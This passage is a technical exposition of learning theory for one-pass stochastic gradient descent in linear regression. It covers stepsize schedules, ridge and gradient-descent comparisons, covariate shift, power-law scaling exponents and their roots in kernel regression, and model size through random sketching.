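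In the worked example, the last 2,048 steps under geometric decay add up to about 374 full-size steps, and the stepsize ends at γ_0/1,024. With p = 1/2, they add up to only 89, and the stepsize ends at γ_0/45. The fast directions therefore finish with too much new noise, and the slower ones have removed less of the noise from the constant phase. With p = 1, the stepsize becomes small enough, but the steps add up to only 8 full-size ones, so most of the noise from the constant phase stays in the weights.

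For s = N/2 and the same permitted γ_0, Wu and colleagues prove that

excess risk (geometric) ≤ C(1 + R log₂ N) × excess risk (polynomial)

for every problem, where C is a constant and

R = [(1/(γ_0N)) Σ_(i≤k) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k) λ_iδ_i²]/σ², with k the number of eigenvalues that are at least 1/(γ_0N).

The comparison is informative only if R log₂ N is not large. This holds if ‖w_0 − w*‖² is at most of order σ²γ_0N/log N. In the worked example with γ_0 = 0.0061, R log₂ N is about 0.7 for σ² = 1 but about 70 for σ² = 0.01, so labels with little noise are again the difficult case. The factor log₂ N comes from the 2022 bias bound, and the later improvement suggests that this bound overstates the risk of geometric decay.

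The theorem is also seriously limited by the size of C, which the constants in the proofs put in the hundreds at least. It therefore rules out a large advantage for polynomial decay as N grows but cannot settle a comparison at any practical N. Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a simulation, in which they ran SGD in 256 dimensions with σ² = 1 on every combination of two covariance matrices and three targets. They tuned each algorithm separately at each sample size by grid search and averaged the results over 20 runs. The last iterate did significantly better with tail geometric decay than with tail polynomial decay. This test was fairer to polynomial decay than the theorem because each schedule had its own best stepsize, while the theorem gives both the same γ_0.

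### The last iterate against the average

The table compares the accuracy of the last iterate with that of averaged SGD. The right-hand column gives the rates Wu and colleagues obtain for the last iterate when s = N/2, the stepsize γ_0 is proportional to 1/log N, and ‖w_0 − w*‖ is bounded. The middle column repeats the earlier rates for averaged SGD with a constant stepsize.

| Spectrum | Iterate average | Last iterate |
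|---|---|---|
| i^(−a), a > 1 | N^(1/a − 1) | N^(1/a − 1) (log N)^(1 − 2/a) |
| i^(−1) ln^(−β)(i + 1), β > 1 | 1/log^β N | 1/log^β N |
| exponential decay | (log N)/N | (log² N)/N |

The rates for the last iterate and averaged SGD differ by at most powers of log N. They are the same for a = 2, and the last iterate has the better bound for a below 2. This advantage comes from the stepsize, because the theorem for the last iterate requires γ_0 to shrink like 1/log N, which keeps more directions out of the head. Averaged SGD would benefit from smaller steps too. With the same stepsize, the bound for the average is better by a factor of (log N)^(1 − 1/a), which is about 3.5 for a = 2 and N = 4,096 with logarithms to base 2.

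With fewer weights than samples, the new bounds come close to the classical theory. If s = 0 and every eigenvalue is above the cutoff, then d_eff = d and the variance error is of order σ²d log N/N, as Ge and colleagues found. Their bias bound for arbitrarily small eigenvalues contains an extra factor of d, which they could not remove. Wu and colleagues' bias bound in this case is of order

(‖w_0 − w*‖² log N/(γ_0N)) × (1 + d log² N/N),

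so the extra factor disappears once N is large compared with d log² N.

### When training and test inputs differ

The covariate-shift paper by Wu and colleagues obtained its sharper bounds while studying a broader problem, in which SGD trains first on M samples from a source distribution and then on N samples from the target distribution. The stepsize decays geometrically in each stage. Both distributions have the same best weights w*, but their covariances differ.

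Suppose that the two covariances share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues μ_i for the source and λ_i for the target. After pretraining alone, with stepsize γ and M_eff = M/log M, the variance error on the target is, up to constants,

(σ²/M_eff) × [Σ_head λ_i/μ_i + (γM_eff)² Σ_tail λ_iμ_i],

where the head contains the directions with μ_i ≥ 1/(γM_eff). The source spectrum determines how much noise each weight retains, and the target spectrum determines how much that noise matters. If the distributions are the same, the bracket reduces to the usual effective dimension. A direction that varies little in the source but a lot in the target is expensive, because λ_i/μ_i is large.

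If the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded and the source inputs vary enough along the target's head directions, on the order of N² source samples are enough to match training on N target samples. Adding finetuning on target data can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In one of the paper's examples, the signal lies in two directions. The first has variance 1 in the target and ε² in the source. The second has variance 1 in the source and √ε in the target, as do many other target directions. To reach an excess risk of ε, training on target data alone takes at least about ε^(−1.5) samples, and pretraining alone takes at least about ε^(−2). Pretraining followed by finetuning takes only about ε^(−1) samples per stage, up to logarithmic factors. Pretraining learns the second direction, and finetuning with a stepsize of about ε then learns the first without picking up much noise from the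 many other directions.

In simulations in 200 dimensions, pretraining helped less when the alignment was poorer. The target eigenvalues were i^(−1.5). The source eigenvalues were i^(−2) with the order of the first k reversed, so a larger k meant poorer alignment. At k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on target data. At k = 10, it did clearly worse, but finetuning on a small number of target samples closed the gap. At k = 20, finetuning needed nearly as many target samples as training from scratch, even after pretraining on 5,000 source samples.

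## How does SGD compare with ridge regression and exact interpolation?

One-pass SGD limits how much noise it fits through its stepsize and running time. Ridge regression does this with an explicit penalty. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_j (y_j − ⟨w, x_j⟩)² + Λ‖w‖²

over the N training samples. A larger Λ gives shorter weights and a looser fit. With more weights than samples, the solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator as Λ tends to zero.

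### Three variance formulas

All three estimators have a variance error of the form σ²(k/N + tail term), up to constants, where k is the number of eigenvalues above a cutoff. The sums in the table run over i > k.

| Estimator | Tail term | Cutoff, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | N Σλ_i² / (Σλ_i)² | Σλ_i / N |
| Ridge regression | N Σλ_i² / (Λ + Σλ_i)² | (Λ + Σλ_i) / N |
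| Averaged SGD | N Σλ_i² / (1/γ)² | 1/(γN) |

The first row gives the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, and the third gives the factor F from averaged SGD. The ridge row comes from *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020).

The error bound for SGD has 1/γ where the bound for ridge has Λ plus the tail sum Σλ_i, so SGD behaves like ridge with penalty Λ = 1/γ − Σλ_i. This penalty is positive because the SGD theorem requires 1/γ to exceed α tr(H), which is larger than any tail sum. When the tail sum is small, the penalty is about 1/γ in total, or 1/(γN) per sample.

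SGD succeeds on every spectrum i^(−a) with a > 1, while interpolation fails on all of them, because interpolation limits the noise only through the tail sum of the eigenvalues. On these spectra the tail sum shrinks as k grows, whereas the 1/γ term that limits the noise in SGD stays fixed.

In the earlier example with λ_i = i^(−2), N = 10,000 and γ = 0.101, the matching penalty is about 9.9. Averaged SGD has a variance error of about 0.0024σ². For ridge with this penalty, the approximate formula from the discussion of tempered overfitting gives 0.00245σ² when the learnabilities L_i sum to N − Λ/κ instead of N. The interpolator's variance error is close to σ², about 400 times larger.

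### The ridge bounds

The bias errors match too. Writing w_i for ⟨v_i, w*⟩, Tsigler and Bartlett bound the bias error of ridge, up to constants, by

((Λ + Σ_(i>k) λ_i)/N)² Σ_(i≤k) w_i²/λ_i + Σ_(i>k) λ_i w_i².

Replacing Λ + Σλ_i by 1/γ gives the bias part for averaged SGD started at zero.

These bounds hold with high probability for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose components don't have to be independent. They also require the N × N matrix of inner products between the tails of the inputs, with Λ added to its diagonal, to have eigenvalues within a constant factor of each other. A large enough Λ ensures this for any spectrum. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove matching lower bounds when Λ ≥ 0 and the components are independent. For the bias, the lower bound applies to the average over random signs of the coordinates of w*.

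The best ridge penalty can be negative. In the earlier example with ten strong directions, 999,990 weak ones and N = 1,000, the weak directions act like a penalty of 1. A penalty of −0.68 cancels about two thirds of that. Ignoring constants, this cuts the bias in the strong directions tenfold but raises the variance error from 0.011σ² to 0.020σ². If w* lies in the strong directions, the negative penalty lowers the total error only when ‖w*‖² is above about 1,000σ².

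SGD can also act like ridge regression with a negative penalty if its steps are larger than the theorem allows. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study noiseless labels that depend only on one strong direction of variance v, alongside d weak directions of variance 1. After one step from zero on a training input x with label 1, SGD with stepsize γ has weights γx. In their model, the best stepsize is γ = v/(v² + d). Ridge regression on the same sample gives the same weights when its penalty is Λ = d/v − d. For v = 100 and d = 50,000, this penalty is −49,500.

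With these values, always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. The interpolator needs 500 samples to reduce this to about 0.25, while the best linear combination of the training inputs needs about 15. When N is well above d/v² but well below d/v, one-pass SGD with a large stepsize comes within a logarithmic factor of that best combination. Its training error is then worse than if it always predicted zero, because its predictions overshoot the training labels.

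### Two differences between SGD and ridge

SGD matches ridge most closely when it averages all its iterates. In the example with λ_i = i^(−2), ridge with penalty 9.9 leaves 9% of the initial error in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and the average of gradient descent on the true risk leaves 10%. Averaging only the last 5,000 of the 10,000 iterates leaves about 0.1%. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu et al.) identifies this faster decay as one advantage of SGD. With tail averaging or the last iterate, the initial error in the head shrinks exponentially, but ridge always leaves a fraction of about (Λ + Σλ_i)/(Nλ_i).

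Ridge has the advantage of allowing a wider range of regularization strengths. Because SGD cannot take arbitrarily large steps, its cutoff 1/(γN) cannot fall below about tr(H)/N. When the eigenvalues decay quickly, ridge can go far lower. Tsigler and Bartlett give an example with exponentially decaying eigenvalues in which the excess risk vanishes with a ridge penalty of Λ = N exp(−N^(1/3)), which is about 4 × 10^(−38) for N = 1,000,000.

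### How many more samples does each method need?

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, compare the sample sizes at which the two methods reach the same excess risk, up to a constant factor. Their version of SGD averages the second half of the run. Let S = Σλ_i w_i²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio, let m be the smaller of N and d, and let

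q = tr(H)/(Nλ_m).

For Gaussian inputs, take any problem and any penalty for which ridge with N samples has an excess risk below σ². SGD with a suitable stepsize then matches ridge if its sample size is at least

(1 + S) × q × log(q√(SN)) × N.

The proof first sets 1/γ equal to ridge's Λ + Σλ_i, up to constants. The bias bounds then agree, but SGD's variance bound is 1 + S times as large as ridge's because the random inputs act like extra label noise. Using c times as many samples and a stepsize c times smaller leaves the bias bound unchanged and divides the variance bound by c, so c = 1 + S is enough. If the matching stepsize is too large for SGD, SGD must use the largest permitted stepsize and run longer, which the factor q and the logarithm account for.

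For λ_i = 1/i and d = N = 10,000, q is about 10. When S is bounded, the theorem then requires log² N ≈ 85 times as many samples, up to constants. If w* points in a uniformly random direction, SGD needs no extra samples. But for λ_i = i^(−2) in infinitely many dimensions, q is about 1.6N, so the theorem requires more than N² samples. The theorem's favorable conclusion about SGD therefore does not cover the spectra used in scaling-law theory.

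Some dependence on q is unavoidable. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 0.00001, and w* lies along the second and contributes a signal of variance 1. With 1,000 samples, least squares has an excess risk of about 0.002σ². SGD with γ = 0.1 removes only 0.1% of the initial error in the weights, so its excess risk is close to 1.

In the opposite direction, Zou and colleagues construct a problem in which ridge needs nearly N² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to match SGD with N. All the signal lies along one direction with eigenvalue λ_1 = 1, and there are many weak directions of equal variance whose squared eigenvalues sum to about 1. Take σ² = 1 and w_1 = 1, and let s = Λ + Σλ_i, where Λ is the ridge penalty. Ridge then has a bias error of about (s/N)² and a variance error of at least about N/s². The product of these two expressions is 1/N for any penalty, so the total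 error is at least about 2/√N. SGD can learn the strong direction even with a small step size γ of about (log N)/N, because the error from its starting point decays exponentially. Its excess risk is of order (log² N)/N.

This advantage appears only at large sample sizes. If we ignore constants, 1/√N is 0.01 and log² N/N is 0.0085 at N = 10,000. At N = 100 million, they are 0.0001 and 0.0000034.

Zou and colleagues also tuned SGD and ridge regression on six 200-dimensional Gaussian problems, combining two spectra with three targets. SGD needed more samples than ridge by a nearly constant factor on the targets least favourable to it. When almost all of w* lay along the first few eigenvectors, SGD needed far fewer samples than ridge.

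The factor q disappears if we exclude ridge penalties too small for SGD to reproduce their effect. *Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (Kahalé, 2026) adds a ridge penalty during the first third of the run, removes it for the rest, and averages the iterates from the final third. The penalty speeds up learning along slow directions, and the later steps reduce the bias it introduces. This method's excess risk is at most about log² N times that of ridge with the same number of samples. The bound holds for every ridge penalty of order 1/N or more per sample and every problem that satisfies standard moment conditions, which don't require Gaussian inputs.

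### When does one method dominate another?

Wu and colleagues add a third method, gradient descent on the training error, which uses all N samples at every step and stops after t steps. They say method A dominates method B on a class of problems if, with each method at its best setting for each problem, A's excess risk is never more than a constant times B's. A's risk may be polynomially smaller on some problems. If neither method dominates, they call the two incomparable.

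On well-specified problems with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio and inputs with independent sub-Gaussian components, **gradient descent dominates ridge**, meaning that its excess risk is at most a constant times ridge's. The constant depends on the signal-to-noise bound and the tails of the inputs. To match a given ridge penalty, gradient descent with step size γ stops at the step t where 1/(γt) equals the penalty divided by the number of samples.

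Most of the comparison is simple when the steps are very small. Consider an eigenvector of the training inputs' empirical covariance, and let z be its eigenvalue divided by the penalty per sample. Along this direction, ridge leaves 1/(1 + z) of the signal unlearned, and gradient descent leaves e^(−z), which is smaller. Ridge fits z/(1 + z) of the noise, and gradient descent fits 1 − e^(−z), which is at most 1.3 times as much. Gradient descent's variance error is therefore at most 1.69 times ridge's. The bias is harder to compare because the empirical eigenvectors differ from those of H. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani had earlier avoided this difficulty by assuming that w* had no preferred direction. Wu and colleagues removed that restriction, although their high-probability theorem still averages over uncorrelated coordinates of w*. On some easy targets, ridge is polynomially worse than gradient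 descent even with its best penalty, so the dominance does not hold in reverse.

**Neither gradient descent nor SGD is always better.** SGD does worse on hard targets under power-law spectra, because one pass is too short to learn the slow directions. Wu and colleagues give an example where SGD does better. It has d ≥ N², one direction with eigenvalue N^(−0.9), and d − 1 others with eigenvalue 1/d. All the signal lies along the first direction and has variance 1. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1, which gradient descent cannot remove by running longer. Gradient descent therefore leaves a fraction of about N^(−0.1) of the first weight unlearned, so its excess risk is at least of order N^(−0.2). The last iterate of SGD with a geometrically decaying stepsize reaches an excess risk of order (log N)/N.

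That example proves the theorem but has little practical relevance. With the theorem's stepsize, SGD multiplies the first weight's error by about exp(−N^0.1/(2 log N)), which is still about 0.9 at a million samples. By this estimate, SGD overtakes gradient descent only at around 10^30 samples.

Gradient descent dominates SGD when the spectrum decays quickly and without large gaps. The exact condition is that, for some constant C and every μ between 0 and λ_1, the eigenvalues below μ sum to at most Cμ times the number of eigenvalues above μ. Exponential spectra satisfy this, as do power laws with a > 1, for which C is about 1/(a − 1). The example above violates it, as does i^(−1) ln^(−β)(i + 1), the spectrum on which interpolation is benign. So if the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, one-pass SGD can beat well-stopped gradient descent by at most a constant factor on a fixed power-law spectrum,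 whatever the target.

### Worst cases under power laws

For spectral exponent a and source exponent b, Wu and colleagues compare each method's worst-case rate with the minimax rate, the best that any estimator can guarantee. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Target | Minimax and gradient descent | Ridge | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: b < a | N^(−(b−1)/b) | same | N^(−(b−1)/a) |
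| Intermediate: a ≤ b ≤ 2a + 1 | N^(−(b−1)/b) | same | same |
| Easy: b > 2a + 1 | N^(−(b−1)/b) | N^(−2a/(2a+1)) | same |

At least one of SGD and ridge regression is always nearly optimal. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the best exponent is 1/3, but SGD achieves only 1/4. With the same a and b = 7, the best exponent is 6/7, and ridge achieves only 4/5.

Ridge stops improving because it shrinks even the largest weights. With a penalty of p per sample, this leaves a bias of order p², while the variance error is of order p^(−1/a)/N. Balancing the two gives an error of order N^(−2a/(2a+1)), however easy the target is. Statisticians call this limit saturation. Averaging all SGD iterates leads to the same limit, so the rates in the SGD column require tail averaging or a decaying stepsize.

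Saturation matters only when the bias limits the rate. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, train a model by ridge on source data and then finetune it on N target samples, using either ridge or one-pass SGD. In one setting, with source eigenvalues i^(−2), target eigenvalues i^(−6) and N^0.75 source samples, their formulas give an error of about N^(−0.94) for both methods, because label noise dominates the error. The best rates are N^(−0.88) from the target data alone and N^(−0.75) from the source data alone.

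## How do power-law spectra produce power-law error rates?

The bounds for one-pass SGD all divide the directions into a head, with eigenvalues above a cutoff near 1/(γN), and a tail, with eigenvalues below it. Error in the head comes from label noise, and error in the tail comes from signal that SGD has not yet learned. If the eigenvalues and the signal both follow power laws, each of these errors is a power of the number of head directions, and therefore a power of N. The derivation below assumes a model of unlimited size; a finite model adds an approximation error.

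### From eigenvalues to exponents

Take λ_i = i^(−a) and λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩² = i^(−b), with a and b above 1, and start SGD at zero. A direction belongs to the head if i^(−a) is at least 1/(γN), so the number of head directions is

k* ≈ (γN)^(1/a).

The noise factor of averaged SGD is F = k*/N + Nγ² Σ_(i>k*) i^(−2a). Replacing the sum by an integral gives k*^(1−2a)/(2a − 1). Since k*^a = γN, the second part of F equals k*/((2a − 1)N), which is a constant multiple of the first. Hence

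variance error ≈ σ²k*/N ≈ σ²(γN)^(1/a)/N.

The unlearned signal in the tail is

Σ_(i>k*) i^(−b) ≈ k*^(1−b)/(b − 1) ≈ (γN)^(−(b−1)/a), up to constants.

That leaves the part of the head's signal that SGD has not quite finished learning. The squared coordinates of w* are i^(a−b), so under full averaging the head contributes

(1/(γN)²) Σ_(i≤k*) i^(2a−b).

For b < 2a + 1, the sum grows like k*^(2a+1−b). Dividing by (γN)² = k*^(2a) gives k*^(1−b), the same order as the tail, so the head only changes the constant. Most of the head's error comes from directions just above the cutoff.

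Up to constants, then,

excess risk ≈ k*^(1−b) + σ²k*/N.

The stepsize affects the error only through k*. A larger k* leaves less signal unlearned but adds more noise. For the last iterate with a geometrically decaying stepsize, N_eff = N/log N replaces N.

### Hard and easy targets

For fixed σ², the two terms balance at k* ≈ N^(1/b), where both are of order N^(−(b−1)/b). To put the cutoff there, SGD needs a stepsize of order

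γ ≈ N^(a/b − 1).

When b is larger than a, this stepsize shrinks as N grows, so we can use it. When b is smaller than a, the stepsize would have to grow with N, but SGD diverges once it exceeds a constant. The best choice is then a constant stepsize near the largest stable one, which gives k* ≈ N^(1/a) and an error of order N^(−(b−1)/a). Almost all of this error is unlearned signal, since the noise contributes only N^(−(a−1)/a).

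Lin and colleagues call targets with b ≤ a hard and those with a < b < a + 1 easy. (The earlier comparison with ridge regression used "easy" only for b > 2a + 1, where ridge does worse than SGD.) They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the last iterate's error in both cases. For easy targets, the best stepsize is of order N_eff^(a/b − 1).

This example uses a = 1.5, b = 2, σ² = 1 and N = 1,000,000, and ignores constants. A constant stepsize of order 1 puts 10,000 directions in the head. The noise then adds 0.01 to the error and the unlearned signal adds only 0.0001, so the total is of order 0.01. For 9,000 of those directions, learning them adds more error from noise than it removes from unlearned signal. The tuned stepsize, N^(−1/4) or about 0.03, leaves the other 1,000 in the head, and the noise and the unlearned signal each add 0.001.

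With the constants included, tuning the stepsize saves about a quarter of the error at a million samples, rather than nine tenths. For Gaussian inputs with this spectrum, Zou and colleagues' theorem allows stepsizes only up to 0.128. With γ = 0.1, k* is about 2,150, F is 0.0032 and the bias part is 0.0007, for a total of 0.0039. With γ = 0.032, the total is 0.0030. The advantage of tuning grows like N^(1/6) and reaches a factor of ten at around a trillion samples.

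The noise level also determines when the stepsize should start to shrink. In this example, reducing the stepsize below 0.1 isn't worthwhile until N reaches about 10,000/(σ²)³, which is 10,000 samples for σ² = 1, 10 million for σ² = 0.1, and 10 billion for σ² = 0.01. Well below this point, the error is mostly unlearned signal and falls like N^(−2/3). Well above it, the error falls like N^(−1/2) with a tuned stepsize and like N^(−1/3) with a constant one. A single problem can thus show three exponents, and a power law fitted to runs with little noise may overestimate how fast the error falls in larger runs.

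### Why the spectrum drops out of the best rate

The rate for easy targets, N^(−(b−1)/b), does not depend on a, for roughly the following reason. With N samples, learning direction i adds about σ²/N of error from noise, whatever the direction's eigenvalue, and removes i^(−b) of error by capturing the direction's signal. Learning it therefore lowers the error only if i^(−b) exceeds σ²/N, which holds for the first (N/σ²)^(1/b) directions. Any method that learns those directions and leaves out the rest has an error of order N^(−(b−1)/b), which is also the minimax rate.

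The eigenvalues determine how quickly SGD learns each direction. In one pass it learns about N^(1/a) directions, which is enough if b ≥ a. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and N = 1,000,000, SGD should ideally learn 10,000 directions, but it learns only 1,000 in one pass, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Learning all 10,000 would take about N^(a/b) steps, or 100 million, which is why several passes over the same data can help with hard targets.

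Ridge regression avoids this difficulty with a penalty of order N^(−a/b) per sample, which is smaller than SGD can imitate in one pass.

### One exponent with two causes

The exponent (a − 1)/a appears in both the 2021 theory of averaged SGD and the 2024 scaling law, but for different reasons.

Zou and colleagues assume that w* has bounded norm. With a constant stepsize, the noise then determines the error rate, which is k*/N ≈ N^(1/a − 1) = N^(−(a−1)/a).

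In their main theorem, Lin and colleagues instead assume that all coordinates of w* are equally large on average, so b = a. Such a w* has infinite norm in infinite dimensions, but its predictions have finite variance. The unlearned signal is then Σ_(i>k*) i^(−a), which is also of order N^(−(a−1)/a).

With bounded norm, cleaner labels and a smaller stepsize both reduce the error. A bounded norm requires b > a + 1, and tuning the stepsize then makes the error fall at least as fast as N^(−a/(a+1)). For a = 2 and a million samples, ignoring constants, this gives an error of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. With equally large coordinates, however, a smaller stepsize only slows learning, and even perfectly clean labels would leave the exponent unchanged.

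For a model of unlimited size, the variance error is about γσ² times the bias error, and this ratio does not shrink as N grows if the stepsize is constant. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate the difference in this case when they describe the variance error in their main theorem as strictly higher order than the other errors. Their scaling law still holds, because including the variance does not change the exponent. The variance becomes negligible at large N only if b < a or if the model is small enough that its size limits the error.

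Their simulations agree with the predicted exponents. They trained with σ² = 1 and an initial stepsize of 0.1, averaged the error over 1,000 random draws of the problem, and fitted a power law in N_eff and model size. The fitted data exponent was 0.34 for a = 1.5 (0.33 predicted) and 0.49 for a = 2 (0.5 predicted).

The noise and the unlearned signal give the same exponent only because the spectrum is an exact power law. At the cutoff, the noise term k*/N equals γk*λ_k*, and the unlearned signal is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. For a power law, that sum is about k*λ_k*/(a − 1), so the two terms agree up to a constant. For the more slowly decaying spectrum i^(−1) ln^(−β)(i + 1), the sum is larger than the noise term by a factor of about ln N. The error is then of order 1/ln^β N if w* has bounded norm, but 1/ln^(β−1) N if its coordinates are equally large.

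### Very easy targets and saturation

If b exceeds 2a + 1, the head sum Σ i^(2a−b) no longer grows with k* because its first few terms dominate. The head's bias under full averaging is then of order (γN)^(−2), however easy the target is. Balancing this bias against the noise gives γN ≈ N^(a/(2a+1)) and an excess risk of order N^(−2a/(2a+1)). For a = 1.5, the exponent stops improving at 0.75, once b reaches 4, although a target with b = 7 would allow 0.86. At a million samples, these exponents give errors of about 0.00003 and 0.000007, again ignoring constants.

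The standard upper bound for the last iterate stops improving earlier, at b = a + 1. It replaces the remaining error in every head direction by its worst case, which gives

(1/(γN_eff)) Σ_(i≤k*) i^(a−b).

For b < a + 1 this is again of order k*^(1−b), but for larger b it stays at 1/(γN_eff). Lin and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to b < a + 1 and do not close the gap between their upper and lower bounds.

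For a model of unlimited size, the limit comes from the bound and not from SGD. Let u be the sum of all stepsizes. Gradient descent on the true risk multiplies the error along direction i by about exp(−u i^(−a)), so its remaining bias is

Σ i^(−b) exp(−2u i^(−a)) ≈ (1/a) Γ((b − 1)/a) (2u)^(−(b−1)/a),

where Γ is the gamma function. This holds for every b > 1. The leading directions contribute almost nothing, because the exponential removes their error almost completely. The random inputs add an error of their own, but if the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, it is at most of the same order as the error from label noise. The last iterate can therefore keep improving as b grows, which agrees with the rates that Wu and colleagues computed in their 2025 comparison with ridge regression. With noiseless labels, the scattering of error into slow directions sets a separate limit.

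### The kernel-regression ancestry

Most of these exponents predate the study of scaling laws and come from kernel regression, which is linear regression on a long or infinite list of features computed from the original input. Statisticians describe such problems with a capacity condition, which specifies how fast the eigenvalues decay, and a source condition, which requires Σ λ_i^(1−2r)⟨v_i, w*⟩² to be finite for some r ≥ 0. A larger r means an easier target. With exact power laws, the terms of this sum are i^(2ar−b), so it is finite when r is below (b − 1)/(2a).

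Caponnetto and De Vito proved the classical lower bound in 2007, and Dieuleveut and Bach restate it in *Non-parametric Stochastic Approximation with Large Step-sizes* (2014). In their version, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than N^(−2ar/(2ar+1)) on all problems with r between 1/2 and 1 and eigenvalues of order i^(−a). If 2ar = b − 1, this rate is N^(−(b−1)/b). Wu and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound for every r ≥ 0.

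Dieuleveut and Bach then showed that a single pass of averaged SGD can reach this rate. For eigenvalues of at most i^(−a), inputs of squared length at most R² and a constant stepsize γ ≤ 1/(4R²), they bound the variance error by

(4σ²/N)(1 + (γN)^(1/a)).

For r < 1/2, their bound on the bias error is 4(γN)^(−2r) times the sum in the source condition, so their analysis gives the same two terms derived above. For a < b < 2a + 1, minimising the total of these terms gives the stepsize N^(a/b − 1) and the optimal rate. For b < a, it gives the slower rate N^(−(b−1)/a). They also found the saturation at b = 2a + 1 and conjectured that giving more weight to later iterates would remove it. Later work on tail averages supports this conjecture.

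The tuned stepsize depends on N, which one may not know in advance. Dieuleveut and Bach also analysed stepsizes that shrink during the run, with the stepsize at step t proportional to t^(a/b − 1). Averaged SGD then reaches the optimal rate for a < b < 2a. For easier targets, their best guarantee is N^(−(2a−1)/(2a)). With either kind of stepsize, the best choice depends on b, a property of the unknown target, so in practice one has to find it by trial on held-out data.

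The later papers added lower bounds for individual problems, general spectra and finite model size. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit the kernel literature with the rates for both hard and easy targets. The table translates between the notations.

| Condition | a and b | Dieuleveut and Bach, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
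| Spectral exponent | a | α | β |
| Source exponent | b | 2αr + 1 | sβ + 1 |
| Boundary between hard and easy | b = a | r = (α − 1)/(2α) | s = 1 − 1/β |
| Boundary for bounded norm of w* | b = a + 1 | r = 1/2 | s = 1 |
| Saturation under full averaging | b = 2a + 1 | r = 1 | s = 2 |

### What makes a target hard?

Kernel regression also gives a and b a concrete meaning. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, consider a target function of D variables that is s times differentiable, and a kernel whose own functions have smoothness m > D/2. Their formulas translate into

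a = 2m/D and b = 1 + 2s/D.

So both exponents depend on the dimension, but b also depends on the target and a on the kernel. The minimax rate becomes N^(−2s/(2s+D)), the standard rate for estimating a smooth function. With s = 5, halving the error takes four times as many samples when D = 10 and about 2,000 times as many when D = 100.

Whether a target is hard therefore also depends on the kernel. The condition b ≥ a becomes m ≤ s + D/2, which fails when the kernel is much smoother than the target, making the target hard for SGD. Fully averaged SGD also saturates when the kernel is too rough, which happens once s exceeds 2m. Dieuleveut and Bach therefore recommend choosing the kernel so that a < b < 2a + 1.

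Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' prototype of a hard target is a step function. The input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 on the left half and +1 on the right, plus noise. Each feature is a wave of frequency k divided by k, so the eigenvalues fall like k^(−2). The signal at frequency k falls at the same rate because a jump has Fourier coefficients proportional to 1/k. This gives a = b = 2, on the boundary, where the one-pass rate and the minimax rate are both N^(−1/2). If we divide each wave by k² instead, the target stays the same but a rises to 4. One pass then gives only N^(−1/4), while the minimax rate is still N^(−1/2).

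For linear regression on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, they estimated α = 1.7 and r = 0.18. These values give b ≈ 1.6, which puts the problem just inside the hard regime. The one-pass exponent is 0.36 and the minimax exponent is 0.38. Ignoring constants, the minimax rate would lower the error by about a fifth at MNIST's 60,000 training images. Estimates of α and r from real data are rough, so a gap this small could easily have the other sign.

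### When does one pass reach the minimax rate?

For b ≥ a, one-pass SGD with a tuned stepsize matches the minimax exponent as long as it avoids saturation. With the geometric schedule, the last iterate still misses the minimax rate by a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) removes that factor for easy targets by using a power-decay schedule, and describes this as the first such result for the last iterate.

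For b < a, one pass is too short, and whether any method reaches N^(−(b−1)/b) depends on the inputs. Gradient descent on the training error reaches this rate if the input components are independent and sub-Gaussian. For kernel features, which are not independent, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved the optimal rate only under an additional condition, which is roughly b > 2 for the smooth kernels above. For smaller b, they did not know the optimal rate for any algorithm, however much computation it used.

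## How does model size enter the scaling law?

The rates so far assume a separate weight for every direction of the input, but a real model has a limited number of weights. To study the effect of model size, Lin and colleagues compress each input to M numbers and train a linear model with M weights on those. A small M leaves an approximation error that more data cannot remove. It also limits the number of directions in which the model can fit label noise.

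### Compressing the input

The compressed input is z = Sx, where the sketch S is a matrix with M rows. Its entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/M, so each coordinate of z is a random linear combination of the coordinates of x. Lin and colleagues draw S once and keep it fixed. The model predicts ⟨v, z⟩, and one-pass SGD trains the weights v from zero. The stepsize starts at γ and halves every N/log N steps, and the last iterate is the output.

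The error on new data has three parts: the noise variance σ², the approximation error of the best possible v, and the excess risk of SGD over that v. The excess risk is that of SGD on an ordinary regression problem in M dimensions with covariance SHSᵀ, so the existing last-iterate bounds apply. Using them requires the noise level and the eigenvalues of this smaller problem.

**The noise** grows slightly. Even the best v leaves a residual, the part of ⟨w*, x⟩ that no linear function of z can reproduce. Like any least-squares residual, it is uncorrelated with z. For Gaussian inputs, the residual and z are jointly Gaussian, so they are also independent, and the residual acts exactly like extra label noise. The smaller problem is therefore well specified, with noise variance equal to σ² plus the approximation error.

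For example, let x have two independent, mean-zero coordinates with variances 1 and 1/4, let z = x₁ + x₂, and let the label be x₁ plus noise. The best linear prediction from z is 0.8z, which leaves a residual of 0.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ with variance 0.2, apart from the label noise. If the coordinates are Gaussian, this residual is independent of z. If they are instead ±1 and ±1/2 with random signs, the covariance is the same, but z determines the residual, which is −0.2 when z = 1.5 and 0.6 when z = 0.5. The smaller regression problem, on z, is then misspecified. The upper bound on the excess risk still holds under the usual fourth-moment condition, but the lower bound requires Gaussian inputs.

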